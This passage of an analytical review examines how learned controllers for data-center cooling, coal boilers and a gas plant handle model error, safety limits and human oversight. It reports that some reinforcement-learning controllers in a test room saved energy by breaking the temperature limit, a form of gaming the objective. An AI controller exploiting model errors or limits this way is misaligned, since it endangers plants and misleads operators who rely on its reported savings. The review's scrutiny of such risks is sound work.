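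Published results from working plants are available for few other learned controllers. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, concludes that for learned cooling "deployment evidence has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication".

### A linear model and three hours of experiments

Lazic and colleagues controlled the air handling units on one floor of a large data center. Each unit blows air over a coil of chilled water, and the controller set the fan speed and water valve on many dozens of units. It had to stay within upper limits on the temperatures in the cold aisles, where the servers draw in air, and on the pressure differences between the cold and hot aisles.

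The model was linear:

*x*[*t*] = Σ *A*ₖ *x*[*t* − *k*] + Σ *B*ₖ *u*[*t* − *k*] + *C* *d*[*t* − 1]

Here *x* contains the temperatures and pressures, *u* the fan speeds and valve openings, and *d* the servers' power and the temperature of the incoming water, neither of which the controller can change. Each step lasts 30 seconds, and the sums run over the last five steps. The team set most of the coefficients to zero because a sensor responds mainly to nearby units. The prediction for a cold aisle used the fans of at most six units.

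A linear model limits how large an error a search can find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model misjudges the effect of each of six fans by 0.005°C per percentage point of speed, and that each fan can move 20 points from the speed at which the model was accurate. The worst error is then 6 × 0.005 × 20 = 0.6°C, however many settings the optimizer compares. A neural network has no such simple limit. It can be accurate at most settings and badly wrong at a few, which a large search will find. The linear model's limit covers only errors in its coefficients, though. Real airflow is not linear, and Lazic and colleagues claim only that the approximation is good enough in the region where the floor operates.

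The old controllers' records were a poor source for the coefficients because those controllers had kept the floor in a narrow range of conditions. The team instead moved every fan and valve at random for three hours, keeping each control within a safe range based on past operation and limiting how much it could change in one step.

Random movement rarely produces extreme combinations of settings. If six neighboring fans moved independently and each spent a fifth of its time near the bottom of its range, all six would be there together only 0.2⁶, or 0.006%, of the time. An optimizer trying to save fan power might put them there on purpose. The three hours therefore tested each control across its range but hardly ever tested the combinations that an optimizer is most likely to choose. For those combinations, the controller relied on the model's assumption that the fans' effects add up.

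Lazic and colleagues also chose an objective that discouraged the controller from exploiting constraints. BCOOLER minimized energy and treated temperature as a limit, so it tended to end up at the limit. Lazic and colleagues gave their controller targets for temperature and pressure and penalized the squared distance from them, along with the squared use of fans and water above their minimum. Saving fan power still pulls the temperature a little above its target, but each further degree adds a larger penalty than the last. The engineers choose the safety margin between the target and the real limit. The controller also made a new plan every 30 seconds and carried out only the first step, so a bad prediction could affect the plant only briefly before the controller replanned from new readings.

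To cope with failed sensors, the team controlled the median reading of each local group. With five sensors in a group, two can fail without moving the median much, but two real hot spots can also develop without moving it much.

The evidence is limited to day-long runs of three versions of the controller and a comparison of one further day of learned control with a week under the existing PID controllers. When both systems were close to their targets, the learned controller cost 6% less than PID control. A version that controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly cost about 9% less. With cool incoming water and a low server load, however, the PID controllers cost less, at 95.3 against 106.4 in the paper's units.

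Both systems were close to both targets about 74% of the time. The old controllers held temperature more tightly but ran at higher pressure. Lazic and colleagues did not report how often any reading went above its upper limit, which would show whether the savings came with violations.

### Penalties for leaving the logged data

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for the same job without experimenting in the server rooms. They used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed set of records. The records covered 20 months in one server room (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in another (about 140,000), in a Chinese data center that hosts a large video-sharing site.

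A policy trained this way has the constraint-exploitation problem in its purest form. The training program must estimate the value of actions that nobody took, and nothing in the records corrects an estimate that is too high. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues describe how such errors build up from one training step to the next and misguide the policy. Their remedy is in the quantity that the policy maximizes, averaged over the records:

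λ*Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) − (π(*s*) − *a*)² − *L*(*s*, π(*s*))

*Q* is the estimated long-run reward of the policy's action π(*s*) in the recorded state *s*. The second term is the squared distance between π(*s*) and *a*, the action that the old controller took. The factor λ scales the first term so that its average size is α, which the developers choose.

Fan speeds and valve openings run from 0 to 1, and a room with 11 units has 22 of these settings. If the policy moved every one by 10 percentage points from its recorded value, the distance term would be 22 × 0.1² = 0.22. With α at 2.5, the lowest value the team tried, the move improves the policy's objective only if it raises the estimated value by about 9% of its average size. With α at 10, the highest, the estimated value has to rise by only about 2%. The team observed that raising α could save more energy, up to a point, and deployed the setting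 that performed best. Choosing α for energy savings can therefore let the policy move further from the recorded settings.

The last term, *L*, measures how consistent two predictors are with each other. One predicts how the room's state will change by the next step, and the other predicts the reverse change from the next state. If the forward predictor gives a 1°C rise at a sensor, the backward one should give a 1°C fall. The two are likely to disagree on actions whose effects the model has not captured, so the penalty steers the policy away from those actions. It resembles the disagreement within BCOOLER's ensemble and has the same weakness, since the predictors can make the same mistake and still agree.

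The policy learned the temperature limit through its reward. For each cold-aisle sensor, the reward subtracts a multiple of ln(1 + exp(*T* − ρ)), where *T* is the reading and ρ is the limit, 25°C. The logarithm is 0.13 at 23°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C. The penalty starts to climb before the reading reaches the limit, which gives the policy a reason to stay below it.

The developers first chose among candidate models using tests on the records and inspections in which the policy's outputs did not reach the air-cooling units. The data center's operator then let the policy run 4 of the 10 or 11 units in each room, later 6, and finally all of them. The developers describe no period in which a person approved each command.

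Each command was the average of the policy's last five outputs. The policy produced one output every five minutes, so a change took 20 minutes to take full effect. If the policy's fan speed output suddenly fell by 30 points, the first command would fall by 6 points. The averaging would also slow the response to a room that was heating up. In describing the control loop, the developers mention this smoothing but no separate rule check between the policy and the units and no automatic return to PID control.

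### What 2,000 hours without a violation covered

In a peer-reviewed paper, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues report more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024 without violating any safety or operational constraint. Their claim about staying within limits is clearer than anything Google or Yokogawa published. Two of the authors' institutions are research institutes, but some authors worked for Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the work.

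In much of the operation that the paper describes, the policy controlled only some of the units. In the main comparison, it controlled every unit for 24 hours in one room and about 55 hours in the other. When it ran four units, the PID controllers on the remaining six or seven could have compensated for a mistake. The policy also shared control in this way during the longest continuous trial, which lasted 14 days in June 2024.

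If violations occurred at random, once every four weeks on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours. For the 79 hours of full control in the comparison, the chance of seeing none would be the same if violations occurred once every 26 hours on average. The record is therefore good evidence against frequent violations in the partly controlled rooms, but much weaker evidence about a policy that controls a whole room by itself.

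The reported savings of 14% to 21% are reductions in the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy to the servers' energy. Full control saved energy equal to roughly 1% of the servers' electricity use. The ratio excludes the chillers, although the policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which could move some of the work to the chilled-water system. The team checked two switches to learned control and found that the pumps' frequency and the water's temperature stayed stable, but it did not report the chillers' power.

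The highest savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing runs in late October and November with two daytime periods in May. The two-week trial is a better comparison because the PID controllers ran the same four units for the next two weeks. The ratio was lower under the learned policy at every server load.

The saving probably did not come from crossing a limit. In a two-day comparison, the cold aisles were slightly colder under the learned policy than under PID control. The model's underestimates of temperatures near 25°C can't explain a saving made further below 25°C.

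The team also built a small test room with 22 servers and one air conditioner, where it could tolerate failures. It set the temperature limit at 22°C and ran several controllers for six hours at each of three loads. Two of them, a reinforcement-learning method from earlier data-center research and an offline method called conservative Q-learning, saved energy but broke the limit. This is the clearest published example of controllers saving energy on real equipment by violating a limit. Conservative Q-learning broke the limit even though it also penalizes its value estimates outside the logged data, so this kind of penalty doesn't guarantee safe behavior. The test doesn't show whether model error caused the violations, since a reward that gave temperature too little weight could also have caused them.

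In another test, the team multiplied the weight on the temperature penalty by 5 and then by 10. The room stayed within its limit each time. With the largest weight, energy use relative to the servers rose by about 4% at low load and fell by about 3% at high load. If the policy had been operating close to the limit, a tenfold penalty should have raised energy use at both loads. It probably wasn't, so the result is reassuring about those six-hour runs but doesn't show how the policy behaves at a limit.

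### Recommendations for coal-fired boilers

Zhan had earlier worked on coal-fired power stations, where a mistake could be much more serious. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that reads 700 to 800 sensors and recommends values for 70 to 100 control variables, such as the settings of the air valves around the burner. The developers merge some of these variables to make the problem smaller. Four Chinese power stations installed the system.

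The developers thought it was impossible to build an accurate physical simulator of a boiler, so they trained a neural network on one to two years of records to use as the simulator instead. They knew the network would be wrong in places, so they filtered its output in two ways before the policy learned from it.

- They added small random noise to the network's inputs and measured how much its prediction moved. If the prediction moved too much, they discarded the simulated step.
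- They estimated how common each remaining situation was in the records. If it was rare, they kept it but reduced its reward, dividing it by a number that grew with its rarity.

In benchmark tests, the team used a scaling factor of 5, which halves the reward for a situation 0.2 below the threshold for "common".

The noise test uses a single network instead of an ensemble. It can miss a problem that BCOOLER's developers had with their early models, which often ignored the settings they were supposed to evaluate. A network that ignores a valve doesn't react to noise in that valve, so the test counts its prediction as reliable. The test can also count a correct prediction as unreliable where the real boiler responds sharply to small changes.

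Training treated safety limits, such as those on load, furnace pressure and temperature, as costs, and the policy had to keep a weighted sum of expected future costs below a threshold. A sum allows trade-offs that an operator might not accept, because a pressure violation counts the same as a temperature violation with an equal weighted cost, and a threshold above zero permits some of both. The penalty for rare situations gave the policy less reason to enter them, but it reduced only the reward. It didn't change the simulator's predicted costs, even where the developers trusted the simulator least. DeepMind's patent has a similar gap, since it describes a margin for uncertainty in the energy forecast but none for the limits.

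DeepThermal only recommended settings, and an operator decided what to change. A control-room screen listed each current setting with the recommended one beneath it and marked large differences in red or yellow. Google's operators found this advisory mode too laborious, and the Yokkaichi operators used it for six months, but at the power stations it was the final design.

The published tests are short. At the Langfang station, three tests in July 2020 lasted 63, 79 and 125 minutes, about four and a half hours in total. At Nanning, the team tested three loads for an hour to an hour and a half each. The largest gains in combustion efficiency, which is 90% to 94% in most modern units, were 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. According to Zhan, Xu and colleagues, a half-point gain at a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year, if the gain lasts all year.

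They reported the largest increase over the starting value, which tends to overstate the gain because picking the highest reading favors upward errors, just as a search favors candidates whose results are overestimated. If efficiency readings fluctuated randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would be about 0.46 points above the average even without any improvement. Other readings suggest that at least part of the gain was real. In one Langfang test, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7°C to 128.1°C, so less heat went up the chimney. In another, the unburned carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%.

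The carbon figure is also evidence about constraint exploitation. Boilers waste heat by warming more air than the coal needs, so an optimizer has a reason to cut the air, but too little air leaves coal unburned. If the controller had exploited a simulator that wrongly predicted complete combustion with too little air, the carbon in the ash should have risen.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues say about limits only that the system ensured safe operation at all four stations and passed acceptance checks by industry experts. Their evaluation of the simulator doesn't help much either, because it lists a root-mean-square error below the mean absolute error for four of the five models compared, including their own. That is impossible when both are calculated from the same data, so one column probably holds a different measure, such as the mean squared error.

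### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

After using FKDPP to control two valves, Yokogawa applied it to a larger task at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. According to Yokogawa (2025), several coordinated FKDPP policies now directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. In such a unit, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide, and steam then drives them out so the plant can reuse the solution.

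As at Yokkaichi, engineers trained the policies in a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to the CENTUM VP control system, which kept the plant's existing safety functions in place. They introduced the policies in three phases, one part of the unit at a time, until the policies controlled the core process. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* adds that the simulator tests covered a wide range of disturbances and the policies' behavior at operating boundaries, and that the interlocks remained intact. Neither account mentions a period in which operators entered the policies' proposals by hand.

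Yokogawa reported that amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and power use by around 5%. It called these results initial and said a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement gives no trial length, number of alarms or record of limits.

The missing record matters more here than it would for a fan, because the unit's purpose is to remove acid gas. If the unit has no slack, using less amine and steam leaves more acid gas in the product. If the simulator overestimated how much acid gas a liter of amine absorbs, training would favor circulating too little. The plant may have used far more amine than it needed, in which case a 15% cut is harmless. Measurements of the acid gas left in the treated gas before and after the change would show whether the cut was harmless, but Yokogawa did not publish them. Aramco's senior vice president, Khalid Al Qahtani, praised the project in the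 announcement but gave no measurements.

Several policies working at once also create a difficulty that Yokkaichi did not have, because when one policy reduces the amine flow, the conditions for the next one change. The early phases could not fully test how the policies would react to one another, since conventional control still ran the neighboring sections. The simulator could test this to the extent that it modeled the links between the sections correctly.

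Yokogawa defines its "autonomous control AI" as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". Engineer Live omits this qualification and says the policies' ability to adapt gives them the robustness that critical energy applications need. It also says that FKDPP needs no predefined model, but then describes the simulator used to train the policies. No published test at Fadhili measures how the policies behave outside their training conditions.

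Vendors' reports from other industries give even less detail. CemNet's *Nippon Steel plant boosts efficiency with ABB automation* describes a cement works in Muroran, Japan, where ABB's software runs the kiln using model predictive control and AI. The software cut heat use by 2.2%. It ran automatically more than 90% of the time in the initial phase, which implies that people took over for less than a tenth of the time. Google and Yokogawa have never published that share for their controllers. The report doesn't explain which part of the software is learned or how it handles model error, so the case is not evidence for or against any of the four measures.

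### Which way of handling model error works best?

The approaches differ most in where their information about untried actions comes from. Lazic and colleagues got theirs from three hours of random experiments, and their tests suggest that these were worthwhile. They also trained a model on three hours of data from a controller that always took the action it currently estimated to be best. Under similar server load and water temperature, running the floor with that model cost 18% to 31% more than with the model from the random experiments. A controller that only takes the actions it estimates to be best learns little about the alternatives, which is why BCOOLER kept exploring in 5% of its decisions.

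Zhan, Zhu and colleagues used the kind of record that Lazic and colleagues had found uninformative, and they describe their data as narrow for the same reason. Their record covered more than a year instead of a week, so it included different seasons and changes in load. They also built the room's layout into the model by linking each sensor to the nearby units. In tests on the small room, removing the consistency penalty made the policy less energy-efficient. They did not remove the penalty on distance from the logged actions, so its contribution is unmeasured.

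The only direct comparison between two of the approaches was also made in the small room. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues report that their policy outperformed every competing method, including one based on the controller of Lazic and colleagues. The comparison was not a fair test of the linear model in that controller, because the room had one air conditioner, and much of the controller's advantage on the Google team's floor came from coordinating dozens. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues also ran the comparison themselves, so it was not independent.

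A simulator can supply any experience its builders can model, including failures. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues argue that the gap between simulated and real server rooms makes policies trained in simulators hardly usable in real data centers. Yokogawa's two plants show that such policies can run chemical processes, where engineers have design data and well-established equations for distillation and absorption. Turbulent air around racks that staff keep moving is harder to model. The choice of approach may therefore depend mostly on the plant. Simulators suit plants whose physics engineers understand, logs suit plants with years of varied records, and experiments suit plants where mistakes do little harm and end quickly, which would rule out three hours of random valve movements on a furnace.

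Each of the three measures leaves different errors. Short experiments miss conditions that did not occur that day, and Lazic and colleagues note that long-running operation might need new rounds of exploration for rare conditions. Penalties for straying from the logged data keep a policy near past practice, so it inherits that practice's flaws, and the log becomes outdated as equipment wears. Both of Zhan's teams planned to retrain every few months. A simulator's errors remain until someone compares it with the plant.

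### What took the place of the missing measures?

| Deployment | Limits on commands | Handling of uncertain actions | Protection outside the model | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google server floor | Safe range and maximum change per step | No check described; linear model and experiments instead | None described | Hours of exploration, then day-long runs |
| Chinese server rooms | Averaging of the last five outputs | Penalties in training | PID control on the other units, until full control | 4 units, then 6, then all |
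| DeepThermal | None described | Filter and penalty in training | Operators enter every change | Advisory mode only |
| Fadhili | None described | None described | Safety functions of the control system | One section at a time |

A penalty in training cannot fully replace a check at run time, because it only compares the policy's actions with recorded actions in recorded situations. Suppose a chiller fails and the water reaching a server room is 5°C warmer than in any of the records. The trained policy still outputs a fan speed, with no indication that the situation is new. The predictions of an ensemble would probably diverge, and a controller like BCOOLER could then hand the plant back to its conventional program. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues tested a sharp drop and rise in server load, and the policy adjusted its fans promptly while the PID controller barely reacted. But the records are likely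 to contain changes in load.

Lazic and colleagues reran the optimization on fresh readings, which helps in a different way. Their controller's plan would account for the warmer water, but it would still rely on coefficients learned on an ordinary day.

At the power stations, the operator was the run-time check. The policy could issue 30 to 50 recommendations at a time, from data that arrived every 20 to 30 seconds, too many for anyone to judge separately. The color coding directs attention to the settings where the policy differs most from current practice. Improvements and simulator errors are both most likely at those settings, so an operator who follows the red numbers without a physical reason for each would give the boiler little protection.
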